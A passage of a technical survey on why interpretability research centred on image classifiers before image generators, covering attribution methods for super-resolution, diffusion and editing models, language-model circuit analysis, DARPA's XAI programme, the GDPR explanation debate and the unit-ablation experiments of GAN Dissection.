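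Classifier methods do not suffice for networks that enlarge photographs, for two main reasons. First, a label describes the whole image, whereas each part of an enlarged photograph corresponds to a particular part of the small one, so an explanation has to be local. Second, explaining pixel values is uninformative, because the brightness of an output pixel depends mainly on the brightness at the same place in the input, and an attribution map would show little else.

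Gu and Dong therefore choose a patch of the output and explain the strength of its edges and texture. The target score is

$$D(P) = \sum_{p \in P} g(p)$$

where $P$ is the set of pixels in the patch and $g(p)$ measures how sharply the enlarged image changes at pixel $p$. A patch of plain grey scores zero and a striped patch scores high. Making every pixel lighter by the same amount leaves the score unchanged. A trained network could have measured the texture instead, but Gu and Dong wanted a simple filter so that the score would not itself need explaining.

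The rest of the method adapts integrated gradients. The usual black baseline has no edges, but it has no colour or brightness either, and Gu and Dong wanted a baseline that lacks only what the score measures. They use a blurred copy of the small photograph. In place of a straight line from baseline to input, the method follows a path on which the blur gradually disappears:

$$\gamma(\alpha) = \omega(\sigma - \alpha\sigma) \otimes I$$

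Here $I$ is the small photograph and $\omega(s)\,\otimes$ stands for blurring by width $s$, so the path starts at the blurred copy ($\alpha = 0$) and ends at the original ($\alpha = 1$). About 100 points on the path are enough. The attributions add up to the difference between the edge score of the enlarged photograph and that of the enlarged blurred copy.

Most networks can enlarge a patch of clear sky well, so Gu and Dong searched more than 30,000 image sections for harder cases and kept 150 on which the networks did badly and differed from one another. For each of 48 networks, they mapped how much each input pixel contributed to the central 16 × 16 patch of each section. The maps differed most in how widely the attributions spread. They measured this spread with an index based on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. The index is near 0 when a few pixels receive nearly all the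 attribution, and it rises as the attribution spreads. It was 0.8 for an early network, FSRCNN, and 18.6 for a later one, SAN, which also reproduced the originals more accurately. Across the networks, the correlation between the logarithm of the index and accuracy was above 0.8.

That correlation does not establish that using more pixels makes a network better, because the networks also differ in size and design. RRDBNet, with an index of 13.4, was no more accurate than EDSR, with an index of 3.0. The target score measures edges, which suits enlargement because the small photograph already determines what the picture shows. But a person studying a generator usually wants to know why it made a window rather than a door, and an edge score does not distinguish them because both have edges.

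### Inputs that nobody can read

A saliency map works because a person can look at the highlighted pixels and see an ear or a patch of grass. A person can't recognise anything by looking at the numbers in a latent vector. A heatmap over a vector of 512 numbers would be a row of 512 coloured cells. If the 37th cell were bright, the viewer would learn that the 37th number mattered, but not what it represents.

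Even the division of the latent vector into 512 numbers is partly arbitrary. A program usually draws each number independently from the same bell curve, so rotating the vector gives another that was just as likely. Suppose an engineer builds a second generator, $G'(z) = G(Qz)$, which rotates the latent vector by $Q$ and then runs the first generator. Both generators make the same images with the same frequency, but their attributions can differ. For example, with two latent numbers and a rotation of 45 degrees, a property that depends only on the first number in $G$ depends equally on both in $G'$.

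Training can encourage each latent number to control a separate property, which researchers call disentanglement. Crabbé and van der Schaar drew a saliency map over the input image for each latent number in encoders trained this way. The maps' interpretability seemed unrelated to how strongly the training had separated the numbers.

A diffusion model's starting noise has spatial positions, so a heatmap over it would have the shape of a picture, but it would only highlight regions of static. Integrated gradients has a further problem because it needs a baseline input, and neither a GAN's latent vector nor a diffusion model's noise has an obvious one. For example, a GAN also turns a latent vector of zeros into an image.

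### The prompt, the seed and SMILE

An image can be attributed to the words in its prompt, which people can read, rather than to unnamed numbers. But the prompt only partly determines the image, because the random seed also affects it. If a researcher deletes "beach" from "a dog on a beach" and the seed changes as well, the new picture may have a different dog for reasons unrelated to the missing word. Keeping the seed fixed removes this confusion, but the explanation then holds only for that seed. Repeating the comparison over many seeds gives a more general answer but requires more images. Testing 60 altered prompts with 20 seeds each, for example, takes 1,200 images.

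Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, attributes an image edit to the words of an instruction. SMILE began as a variant of LIME for classifiers. The editing models take in a photograph and an instruction such as "Transform the weather to make it snowing", and the photograph already fixes much of the result. Dehghani makes an edit with the full instruction, then deletes various combinations of words and edits the same photograph again. A feature extractor called DINOv2 turns each edited image into a list of numbers, and a statistical distance $\Delta_j$ measures how far the $j$-th edit lies from the full-instruction edit. A weighted sum then approximates these distances:

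$$\Delta_j \approx \theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i z_{ji}$$

The value $z_{ji}$ is 1 if the $j$-th instruction kept word $i$ and 0 if it did not. Each fitted coefficient $\theta_i$ measures the influence of word $i$, and colouring the words by their coefficients gives a heatmap over the instruction. In the method's general description, altered instructions that resemble the full one get more weight in the fit, but the chapter on image editing derives the weights from the images instead.

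"Snowing" had by far the most influence in the example. With 64 altered instructions, the weighted sum accounted for 72% of the variation in distance for the editor InstructPix2Pix, 62% for Img2Img-Turbo and only 13% for Diffusers-Inpaint. For InstructPix2Pix, the share fell from 78% with 32 altered instructions to 51% with 256, which suggests that one coefficient per word is too simple to describe many combinations. When Dehghani repeated the procedure 1,000 times, the word coefficients had a standard deviation of 0.127 for InstructPix2Pix and 0.008 for Img2Img-Turbo. The larger figure could come from noise in the editor or from the choice of words to delete, and the test does not separate the two.

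To check the heatmaps, Dehghani marked the keywords in each instruction in advance and tested whether they had the most influence. For InstructPix2Pix, a keyword outranked an ordinary word about 89% of the time across ten instructions. But a person chose the keywords based on which words they thought should matter, so this test has the same weakness as judging a saliency map against a hand-drawn outline. Deleting words also produces instructions such as "Transform the to it", which are as unnatural as a photograph full of grey squares. Dehghani lists this as a limitation of the method.

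SMILE gets its target score by measuring the distance between two images instead of describing one. The distance grows when the snow disappears, but it would also grow if the street changed colour. The heatmap therefore shows that "snowing" changed the picture greatly, but a person has to look at the images to find out how.

### One network, many steps

A GAN makes an image in one pass, so each unit has one grid of activity for each image. In the diffusion model of Ho and colleagues the same network runs 1,000 times, and each unit has 1,000 grids. Early on, its input is almost pure noise, and near the end it is almost a finished picture. A description of what the unit responds to may hold for some steps and fail for others. The effect of the starting noise $x_T$ on the finished image $x_0$ passes through all of them:

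$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_T} = \frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_1}\,\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial x_2}\cdots\frac{\partial x_{T-1}}{\partial x_T}$$

Backpropagation avoids writing out these tables, but it needs the activity of every layer at every step, which the program must store or recompute. Later steps also complicate an intervention at one step, because they process the altered image and may strengthen or undo the change.

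Methods that hide parts of the input don't need gradients, but they must run the model many times. At nine seconds per image, calculated from Rombach and colleagues' figures, the 1,000 runs for a typical LIME explanation would take two and a half hours. Faster sampling methods, such as that of Song and colleagues, shorten this time but still need more than one step per image.

### Language models as a test

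Image generators differ from classifiers in two ways, because they generate and because their output is an image. Language models help separate these differences because they generate text rather than images. A language model extends a text one token at a time. A token is a character, a word or part of a word from a fixed list, and at each step the network scores every token on the list.

The networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) read text one character at a time, carried a memory forward, and predicted the next character from a fixed list. The list had 87 characters for *War and Peace* and 101 for the Linux kernel's source code. Karpathy and colleagues call this output a classifier at each time step. The character that came next in the text was the ground truth, so they could count errors, sort them by type and compare networks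 on each type. The best network did better than a simpler model limited to the preceding 20 characters, especially on characters that depend on something much earlier in the text.

They also found memory cells with a recognisable function. One cell tracked line length, starting high on each new line and declining with every character. Another was active inside quotation marks and stayed active through a quotation of about 230 characters, although the training signal reached back only 100. They could find these cells without a target score by colouring text according to a cell's activity, because any reader can see where a quotation begins and ends. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process* (2017) cautions that interpreting cells this way rarely supports definite conclusions and becomes less useful as networks grow.

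The scores matter more when researchers want to trace how a network reaches an answer. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how a small language model, GPT-2 small, completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". Their main target score was the difference between the scores, or logits, of the two names:

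$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}) = \log \frac{p(\text{Mary})}{p(\text{John})}$$

Over 100,000 sentences, the difference between the two names' scores averaged 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of cases, but its average probability was only 49% because the model also assigns probability to words that are not names. The difference compares only Mary and John, so it is not affected by those other words.

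Wang and colleagues then worked backwards from this number. They replaced the output of one attention head (a component that copies information between positions in the text) with its output for a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the difference fell. They found that a few heads near the end of the network copy the name into the answer. They repeated the procedure on whatever influenced those heads, and found some heads that suppress the repeated name and others that detect the repetition. Their final account, which has 26 heads, did not pass the hardest of their own tests, but they had a number to guide each step of the search. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same task, lists the single-token answer as one reason for choosing it, because it makes success easy to score.

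Longer outputs bring part of the problem back. *DEX-AR* (2026), which concerns models that write text about images, notes that most explanation methods assume a fixed output and struggle with token-by-token generation. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) handles whole texts with "scalarizers", functions that turn a text into a number. One averages the log probabilities that the model, given an altered prompt, assigns to the tokens of its original answer. If those probabilities are not available, another measures the similarity between the original answer and a new one, much as SMILE compares two images. Only the second option is open to a GAN, because it cannot compute how probable a given image is.

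### Image generators that score tokens

Some image generators work like language models. *Visual Autoregressive Generation with Next Token Imagination* (2026) describes the usual design. An encoder divides an image into a grid and replaces each cell with the number of the closest entry in a codebook, a fixed list of visual patterns. The generator learns to predict these entries one after another, and a decoder turns the finished grid into pixels. At each step the generator scores the codebook entries, so a researcher could explain the difference between two entries' scores exactly as Wang and colleagues did.

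The result would mean much less, because codebook entries are not words. *Understand Before You Generate* (2025) reports that when an object in an image is transformed, the encoder may assign it entirely different tokens. The codebook was trained to compress and reconstruct images, not to tie each entry to a kind of object, so no two entries stand for "dog" and "cat" the way two tokens stand for "Mary" and "John".

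In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study the newest of these models, which predict a whole grid of tokens at once, starting with a coarse grid and moving to finer ones. They describe the interpretability of these generators as largely underexplored. Instead of explaining token scores, they measure how strongly each position in each layer draws on particular words of the prompt. They then replace a phrase such as "The Batman" with "a person" at the top 5% of positions. When they used this method to suppress violence in the generator Infinity-8B, detected cases fell from 1,282 to 251 over 4,703 prompts. However, image quality on ordinary prompts worsened, with the Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) rising from 29.3 to 46.2. The intervention shows that the positions matter, but the part of the explanation people can read still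 comes from the words of the prompt.

| Model | Random choices | Passes per output | Output scores that a person can name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | none | one | labels |
| Super-resolution network of the kind Gu and Dong studied | none | one | none |
| Language model | usually, at each token | one per token | tokens |
| Token-based image generator | usually, at each token | many | none |
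| GAN | latent vector | one | none |
| Diffusion model | starting noise | many | none |

The last column separates models that output images from models that output labels or text, whether or not they generate. The missing target score, the most serious obstacle, therefore comes mainly from the image output. Generation introduces the seed and most of the repeated passes. These make explanations slower and narrower, but researchers have explained language models despite them. The unreadable latent vector comes from how certain generators take in their randomness, and a prompt only partly solves that problem.

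A researcher can get the missing score by running a classifier on the generated picture, then trace the classifier's score for "dog" back through the classifier and the generator to the latent vector or the prompt. This takes one backward pass, and the resulting explanation is about something people recognise. But the explanation also depends on both networks. If the classifier recognises dogs partly by the grass around them, whatever makes the generator draw grass will seem to help it draw a dog.

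## Which models, funders and laws directed early research

The lack of a target score would have made image generators hard to study in any decade. It does not explain why tools for classifiers multiplied from 2013 on, or show whether funders and lawmakers contributed. Researchers often stated why they studied a particular network but rarely why they did not study others, so claims about what caused the imbalance are mostly inferences from dates, grants and the content of the papers.

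### How uneven the research was

In 2018, while the imbalance still existed, Bau and colleagues wrote in *GAN Dissection* that most earlier work on visualizing networks had concerned classifiers, and that how a network generates an image was "much less explored". They had a reason to stress this, since it made their own paper more original, but a later count supports their claim.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed papers from twelve large computer science conferences held between 2014 and 2020 and found 312 that introduced a method for explaining a model. Of these, 63% dealt with classification, 75% dealt with neural networks, and 64% explained single outcomes. The review sorts tasks into classification, regression, policy learning (choosing actions) and "other", with no separate category for image generation.

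The 63% includes classifiers of text and tables as well as images, and Nauta and colleagues warn that their choice of conferences may have affected it. The figure also depends on their search method, which looked for titles containing words that begin with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". That search finds Grad-CAM, whose subtitle contains "visual explanations", but misses *GAN Dissection*. Their material did include some work on generators, since their bibliography lists two papers from 2020 on the latent space of GANs.

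The review of diffusion models by Lakhani and colleagues covers only work from 2020 on. Of the 81 studies they kept, 73 concern image generation, with or without a text prompt. These 81 studies can't be divided by the 1,489 records they started from to get the share of diffusion research that deals with interpretability, because those records included duplicates and work on diffusion in physics or social networks. Neither review counts work on image classifiers and image generators over the same years by the same rules. Classifiers clearly received more attention before 2018, but it is unclear how much more.

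### ImageNet and ready-made classifiers

In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet challenge with a deep network that had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. A year later Zeiler and Fergus wrote at the start of "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" that they were studying such networks because they did impressively well on ImageNet and nobody clearly understood why. They also wanted to build better classifiers. Their pictures of the first layers revealed flaws in the winning design, and changing those layers lowered the error.

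Published classifiers let interpretability researchers test their methods without training networks of their own. Training a network like VGG-16 took its designers two to three weeks on four graphics processors, but they published the weights. Caffe, a free software package released in 2014, had a "Model Zoo" where anyone could download trained classifiers. Selvaraju and colleagues took their VGG-16 from there, and Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated LIME on a network that Google had trained. A group with a new explanation method could test it within days on the same network its competitors had used.

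None of these researchers wrote that they chose classifiers because trained ones were free to download. But the availability of trained models also mattered when research turned to image generators. Bau and colleagues started with already trained versions of Progressive GAN, which Karras and colleagues at NVIDIA had introduced in October 2017.

### Image quality before 2017

Bau and colleagues trace the improvement in GAN images from the simple digits and faces of the first GANs, in 2014, to natural scenes in 2015 and 2016, and then to photorealistic portraits about 1,000 pixels wide. By 2018, a single GAN could generate a thousand categories of object. Studying how a generator makes a door requires images with recognisable doors, and GANs produced few of these in their first few years.

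Some evidence suggests that image quality also affects what researchers find inside a generator. When Bau and colleagues compared three versions of Progressive GAN, the versions with more realistic images had more units that matched a kind of object. But all three came from the same model family and the same group, so the comparison does not show what researchers would have found inside a GAN from 2014.

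Low image quality made some questions about generators impossible to ask and others more pressing. Bau and colleagues, for example, looked inside a GAN to find what causes its "terribly unrealistic" pictures. Zeiler and Fergus had earlier treated a classifier's weaknesses as a reason to look inside it.

### DARPA's programme

The best-documented funder is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for research for the US military. In August 2016 it published a call for proposals titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. According to the call, the research should help people who depend on an AI system's decisions, recommendations or actions, such as an intelligence analyst who needs to know why a program has flagged certain activity for further investigation.

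DARPA's call set challenge problems in two areas. In one, a system had to classify events in a mixture of media such as video and text. In the other, it had to learn how a simulated autonomous vehicle or similar machine should act. Neither area involved explaining a generated image. DARPA said at the time that it chose them because they represented two important kinds of machine learning (classification and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward) and two military needs, intelligence analysis and autonomous systems.

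The call presents generative models as a means of explanation. It suggests that developers might replace an opaque network with a richer model built from concepts, and gives Bayesian Program Learning, a generative method, as an example. A funded team at Charles River Analytics later took a related approach. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) reports that the team used generative probabilistic models to explain networks trained for classification and reinforcement learning.

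Work began in May 2017 with eleven development teams. Five worked only on classifying data, three only on autonomous systems and three on both, so eight of the eleven dealt with classification. Gunning and Aha illustrate the aim with a system that labels a picture "cat" with a probability of 0.93. In future, the system should add that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws. They planned to judge explanations through experiments comparing people who did the same task with full, partial or no explanations. They would measure how well the users performed, how well they understood the system and whether they trusted it to the right degree. All of this assumes that the user has to accept or reject an answer.

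Later accounts match the documents from the time. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes DARPA's programme as focused largely on explaining specific decisions of deep networks after the fact. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a retrospective by participants, lists generative modelling with image classification and translation among the tasks on which deep networks were advancing rapidly in 2016. Image generation was therefore already a visible success when DARPA's planners chose what to study.

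DARPA's programme cannot have started the work on classifiers, because gradient saliency, the occlusion method and class activation mapping all existed before the call, which cites Zeiler and Fergus and LIME as promising examples. It may have kept researchers working on classifiers, but that effect had limits, since the programme also helped to pay for *GAN Dissection*, a study of image generators. Bau and colleagues also thank the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, NVIDIA and the US National Science Foundation, which gave one of its grants under the title "Advancing Visual Recognition with Feature Visualizations". Researchers who wanted to study generators could evidently do so with money intended for research on recognition.

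### The European dispute over a right to explanation

The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation in April 2016, and it took effect on 25 May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include decisions permitted by consent or a contract, but in those cases the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the outcome. Articles 13 to 15 require the organisation responsible to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" occurs only in recital 71, part of the introductory text, which helps courts interpret the regulation but does not create rights.

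Goodman and Flaxman predicted in 2016 that the regulation would in effect create a "right to explanation", and presented this as an opportunity for computer scientists. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed the following year. They argued that the binding articles required a company only to describe in general how its system works, which it can do in advance, and not to explain a particular decision afterwards. They noted that the European Parliament had proposed including a right to an explanation in the articles, but that the final text left it out. Selbst and Powles replied that information is only meaningful if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision, and that this amounts to a right to explanation whatever the law calls it.

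The Court of Justice of the European Union came closer to Selbst and Powles's position in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that giving her a complicated formula would not be enough.

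The dispute influenced some research. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell designed counterfactual explanations in 2017 with the regulation in mind. These give the smallest change that would have changed the result, for example "you would have received the loan if your income had been £45,000". Their experiments used tables of law students' grades and patients' diabetes risk, not photographs.

The law could strengthen demand for explanations once opaque networks were worth using, but it did not produce the first tools for images. A rule about decisions that affect people gives little reason to study either an image generator or a classifier of dog breeds, because neither makes such decisions. Gradient saliency and the occlusion method also both appeared in 2013, before the regulation. The EU's earlier directive, from 1995, already restricted automated decisions and entitled people to know the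 logic behind them, yet no comparable wave of explanation tools followed in the next fifteen years.

### Credit and medicine

Since the 1970s, long before deep learning, US law has required lenders to tell rejected applicants the specific reasons for the refusal. Lenders scored credit from tables of income, debts and payment history, so the law encouraged simple scoring formulas and, later, explanations of models for tabular data. The law could explain part of the 63% that Nauta and colleagues counted, since their figure includes such models, but it doesn't explain why people drew saliency maps over ImageNet photographs.

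Medicine had a stronger connection with images, but its best-known warning came from tabular records. Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk. Patients with asthma had died less often because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger. The researchers could find the error because the model was simple enough to read, and they argued for using such models.

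Researchers working on medical images mostly borrowed existing tools. CheXNet, which Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues introduced in 2017, detected pneumonia in chest X-rays and marked the suspicious area with class activation mapping. Its makers started with a network already trained on ImageNet photographs and retrained it on X-rays. Both the classifier and the mapping method came from research on everyday photographs, so in this case medical demand extended the use of tools that already existed.

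In November 2017 a DARPA programme update listed medicine, finance, law, transport, security and the military as areas with a need for explanation. Its examples of user questions included "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?" By then, people in quite different fields were describing the problem in nearly the same words, which makes each field's influence hard to trace.

### Early work on generators

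Early researchers could study generative models as well as classifiers, and some did. Part of that work is older than the ImageNet challenge.

Erhan, Bengio, Courville and Vincent examined deep belief networks in 2009. Such a network learns the patterns in its training images without labels and can generate new images that resemble them. To find out what a unit responds to, they searched for the input $x$ that makes its activity $h$ as high as possible:

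$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x \rVert = \rho} h(x)$$

The condition keeps the image's overall strength fixed at $\rho$, because otherwise the search could raise the activity just by making the image more intense. They also tried a method that relies on the network's ability to generate images. They fixed one unit at its "on" value, let the network produce images, and averaged them. The images were small, either handwritten digits or patches of natural scenes.

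In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied the first of these methods to an ImageNet classifier and used it alongside their saliency maps. The method had already worked on a network trained without labels, and researchers applied it to classifiers after classifiers began to win competitions. This supports the idea that interpretability researchers studied whichever networks performed best at the time.

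In 2015, Radford, Metz and Chintala introduced DCGAN, a convolutional GAN that made bedroom pictures of 64 × 64 pixels, and examined its internal units. They drew 52 boxes around windows in 150 generated images and trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) to tell from the activity of the generator's units whether a position lay inside a box. They then switched off all 200 units with a positive weight, meaning those whose activity indicated a window, and generated the pictures again. Most windows disappeared, and some turned into similar-looking objects such as doors or mirrors.

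The window experiment intervened on a generator three years before *GAN Dissection*. Bau and colleagues cite the earlier paper for its other experiments, which changed the latent vector and observed the effect, and describe their own work as the first systematic analysis of a GAN's internal representations. The window experiment was less systematic because it tested only one kind of object in one generator. It also required someone to draw the boxes by hand.

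Other researchers tried to make the latent vector readable during training. InfoGAN, which Chen, Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, divides the generator's input into ordinary noise $z$ and a short code $c$. A further network, $Q$, examines each generated image and guesses which code produced it. Training then pursues two goals at once:

$$\min_{G,Q}\max_D\; V(D,G) - \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c \mid G(z,c))\big] + H(c)\Big)$$

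$V(D,G)$ is the usual GAN objective, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added term, and $H(c)$ measures how unpredictable the code is. Suppose the code takes one of ten equally likely values, so that $H(c) = \log 10 \approx 2.30$. If $Q$ can only guess, it gives each value a probability of 0.1, so the average logarithm is −2.30 and the bracket equals 0. If $Q$ always gives the correct value a probability of 1, the logarithm is 0 and the bracket equals 2.30. The generator can therefore reduce its penalty by making the code visible in the picture.

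When the network was trained on handwritten digits without labels, the ten values corresponded roughly to the ten digits, and two further codes controlled slant and stroke width. But the formula doesn't determine which property a code will control, so a person still has to look at the pictures and name it.

β-VAE (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) changed a different generator, the variational autoencoder. An encoder converts an image $x$ into a range of likely latent vectors, $q(z \mid x)$, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from one of them. Training maximizes

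$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

where the first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second penalizes latent vectors whose distribution departs from $p(z)$, in which every number varies independently. An ordinary variational autoencoder has $\beta = 1$. A larger value makes it costly to store information in the latent vector, and the network then tends to use separate numbers for separate properties, such as the rotation of a chair and the width of its seat. The price is blurrier images, because less detail passes through.

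Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that no method can separate the properties of unlabeled images unless it makes assumptions about the model or the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random seed and the training settings affected the result more than the choice of method.

### What each cause predicts

Dates rule out some of the stronger claims about funders and laws.

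| Year | Recognition models | Image generators | Funders and laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | deep network wins ImageNet; gradient saliency; occlusion | | EU directive of 1995 in force |
| 2014–2015 | Caffe's Model Zoo; class activation mapping | first GANs; DCGAN's window experiment | |
| 2016 | LIME; Grad-CAM | InfoGAN | EU regulation adopted; DARPA's call |
| 2017 | Network Dissection; integrated gradients | β-VAE; Progressive GAN | DARPA's teams start work |
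| 2018 | sanity checks | *GAN Dissection* | EU regulation takes effect |

The order of events supports the idea that success on ImageNet drove the research. Tools for interpreting classifiers appeared soon after 2012, and work on interpreting generators grew once generators began to succeed. Zeiler and Fergus also named ImageNet performance as their starting point at the time.

Demand from regulators, lenders and hospitals was probably not the main reason early research focused on classifiers and detectors. If it had been, most early methods would explain single decisions about people. Nauta and colleagues' finding that 64% of methods explained single outcomes partly fits this. But the early image tools explained how models classified photographs of animals and household objects, and some work, including Network Dissection and the search for images that most activate a unit, did not explain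 decisions.

Low image quality did not prevent all work on the inside of GANs before 2017. Radford and colleagues carried out the window experiment with 64 × 64 pictures, but they had to draw boxes by hand to find objects. The segmentation model that Bau and colleagues used to label generated scenes dates from 2018 and could recognise 336 classes of object. Better pictures, downloadable generators and capable segmentation models arrived within about a year of one another, so the dates do not show which of them made *GAN Dissection* possible.

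ImageNet's influence is also hard to separate from the technical obstacle, because human labels supplied both the competition and the target score. The DCGAN paper allows a small comparison, since Radford and colleagues examined both networks of the same GAN. For the discriminator, they used guided backpropagation, a tool from classifier research, to make maps that highlighted beds and windows. These maps could be drawn on a picture because the discriminator takes an image as input. In the generator, the same tool would have led back to a latent vector of 100 unnamed numbers, and they switched units off instead. The people, year, image quality, funding and law were the same for both networks. This is only one paper, and Radford and colleagues did not explain their choice of tools, but it suggests that the technical obstacle had an effect of its own.

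The influence of DARPA and of the European regulation is hardest to separate after 2016. Nauta and colleagues found only five relevant papers from 2014 and three from 2015, then a steady rise from 2016 and a particularly large increase in 2018. By then DARPA's teams had been working for about a year, the regulation took effect that May, and deep learning was growing. The review sorts papers by data, model, task, problem, method and type of explanation, but not by funding. Counting papers by funder would show how many came from DARPA's teams, but not how many of those researchers would have studied classifiers anyway.

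## How researchers learned to study image generators

Radford and colleagues had to mark windows in generated pictures by hand to find the units that produce them. Three years later, Bau and colleagues' *GAN Dissection* used a segmentation model, which can outline hundreds of kinds of object in as many pictures as the generator makes. The outlines supply the missing target score, because a researcher can count the pixels labelled "window", change something inside the generator, and count again. Much of the later work on generators also computes the target score by running a second network on the generated picture.

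### Matching units to objects

The activity in an inner layer of a GAN must contain everything needed to draw a tree, because the later layers make the picture from that activity alone. Bau and colleagues therefore assumed the information was there and asked how the generator stores it. Drawing a tree might depend mainly on a few units, or on small contributions from every unit in the layer.

Bau and colleagues first generated pictures of one kind of scene, such as churches or kitchens, and ran the segmentation model on each picture. The model was trained on ADE20K, a collection of labelled photographs of scenes, and could recognise 336 classes of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. They also divided each object into top, bottom, left and right halves, so that they could accurately name a unit that was active only on, say, the upper half of a chair.

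Bau and colleagues then compare each unit's activity with the outlines, using the same overlap measure as Network Dissection. For each pair of unit and object, they choose the threshold for counting the unit as active so that its active locations give the most information about where the object is.

In a generator of dining rooms, 31 of the 512 units in one layer matched tables or parts of tables. One of these units had an overlap of 0.34 with tables that differed in colour, material, shape and viewing angle. In a generator of living rooms, 65 of the 512 units in one layer matched sofas. The matches varied with depth across this generator's 14 convolutional layers. Almost no units in the first layer matched an object, many in layers 4 to 7 did, and from layer 10 on the units mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

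### Switching units off and on

To test whether the matching units also cause an object to appear, Bau and colleagues force a set of units $U$ to zero (ablation) or to a high value (insertion) and let the later layers finish the picture. If $f$ stands for the later layers and $r_{\text{rest}}$ for the activity they leave unchanged, the two pictures are

$$x_{\text{off}} = f(0,\; r_{\text{rest}}), \qquad x_{\text{on}} = f(k,\; r_{\text{rest}})$$

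The constant $k$ holds each unit's average activity at positions where the object is present. The average causal effect of the units on an object $c$ is the difference in how much of the object the segmentation model finds:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}\big[s_c(x_{\text{on}})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}\big[s_c(x_{\text{off}})\big]$$

Here $s_c$ is 1 where the segmentation model detects the object and 0 elsewhere, and the average is over latent vectors $z$ and positions $P$. To make rare and common objects comparable, Bau and colleagues divide the difference by the share of the picture that the object normally covers. Suppose trees normally cover 10% of a picture, 25% after insertion and 2% after ablation. The effect is (0.25 − 0.02) / 0.10 = 2.3. If doors normally cover 1%, 2.5% after insertion and 0.2% after ablation, the effect is also 2.3.

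Objects usually depend on several units, and there are about $4 \times 10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 units from 512. Bau and colleagues therefore give each unit a number $\alpha_u$ between 0 (leave the unit alone) and 1 (apply the full intervention) and adjust all 512 numbers by gradient descent:

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha}\big(-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2\big)$$

The first term rewards a large causal effect and the second keeps the values small, so only units that matter to that effect get high values. The 20 units with the highest values form the set.

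In a generator of conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units were chosen. Doing the same for chairs and tables made them smaller and sparser but rarely eliminated them. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned how optional each object is, since a conference room nearly always has chairs. Alternatively, chairs may depend on more than 20 units. Bau and colleagues used 20 for every object to keep the comparisons equal, but the sofa and table counts show that many more units can match one kind of object.

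Whether units can add an object to a picture also depends on the surroundings. When Bau and colleagues switched on 20 door units at one point in a picture of a church, a door appeared if the point was on a building, and its size, style and angle suited the wall. The same change produced no door in the sky or on a tree, so the later layers must have suppressed it there. They traced the size of the change through those layers but could not explain how the suppression works.

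### Repairing a generator

Bau and colleagues also used ablation to improve pictures. For each of 512 units, they looked for visible flaws in the ten pictures, out of 1,000, in which the unit was most active. In about ten minutes, a person could find 20 units that were most active in flawed pictures. Switching them off lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of the distance between generated and real images, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it almost unchanged, at 43.17. Human raters judged the repaired picture more realistic than the original in 72.4% of comparisons, compared with 49.9% when random units were switched off.

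Bau and colleagues computed the FID figures on 10,000 pictures in which the faulty units were highly active, so the figures show how much ablation helps the pictures that need it most, not how good the generator's output is on average. The comparison with random units rules out the possibility that removing any 20 units would have helped.

The segmentation model could not have found these units, because "flaw" is not one of its classes. Bau and colleagues automated the search by generating 200,000 pictures and calculating an FID for the 10,000 that most activated each unit. Ten of the 20 units with the worst FIDs were among those that people had picked. Ablating the automatically selected units lowered the FID to 27.6, almost as far as ablating the manually selected ones. This comparison somewhat favours the automatic method, because it selected units by the same measure used to evaluate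 it.

### What the segmentation model missed

Bau and colleagues tested how reliable the automatic names were by asking people to describe 512 units of a living-room generator in one or two words. Each unit got between five and nine descriptions. For 201 units, at least half the descriptions were the same word. The segmentation model gave a confident name to 154 of these units, and 104 of those names matched the word people had used. Most of the other names were close in meaning, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". Raters accepted 149 of the 154 automatic names.

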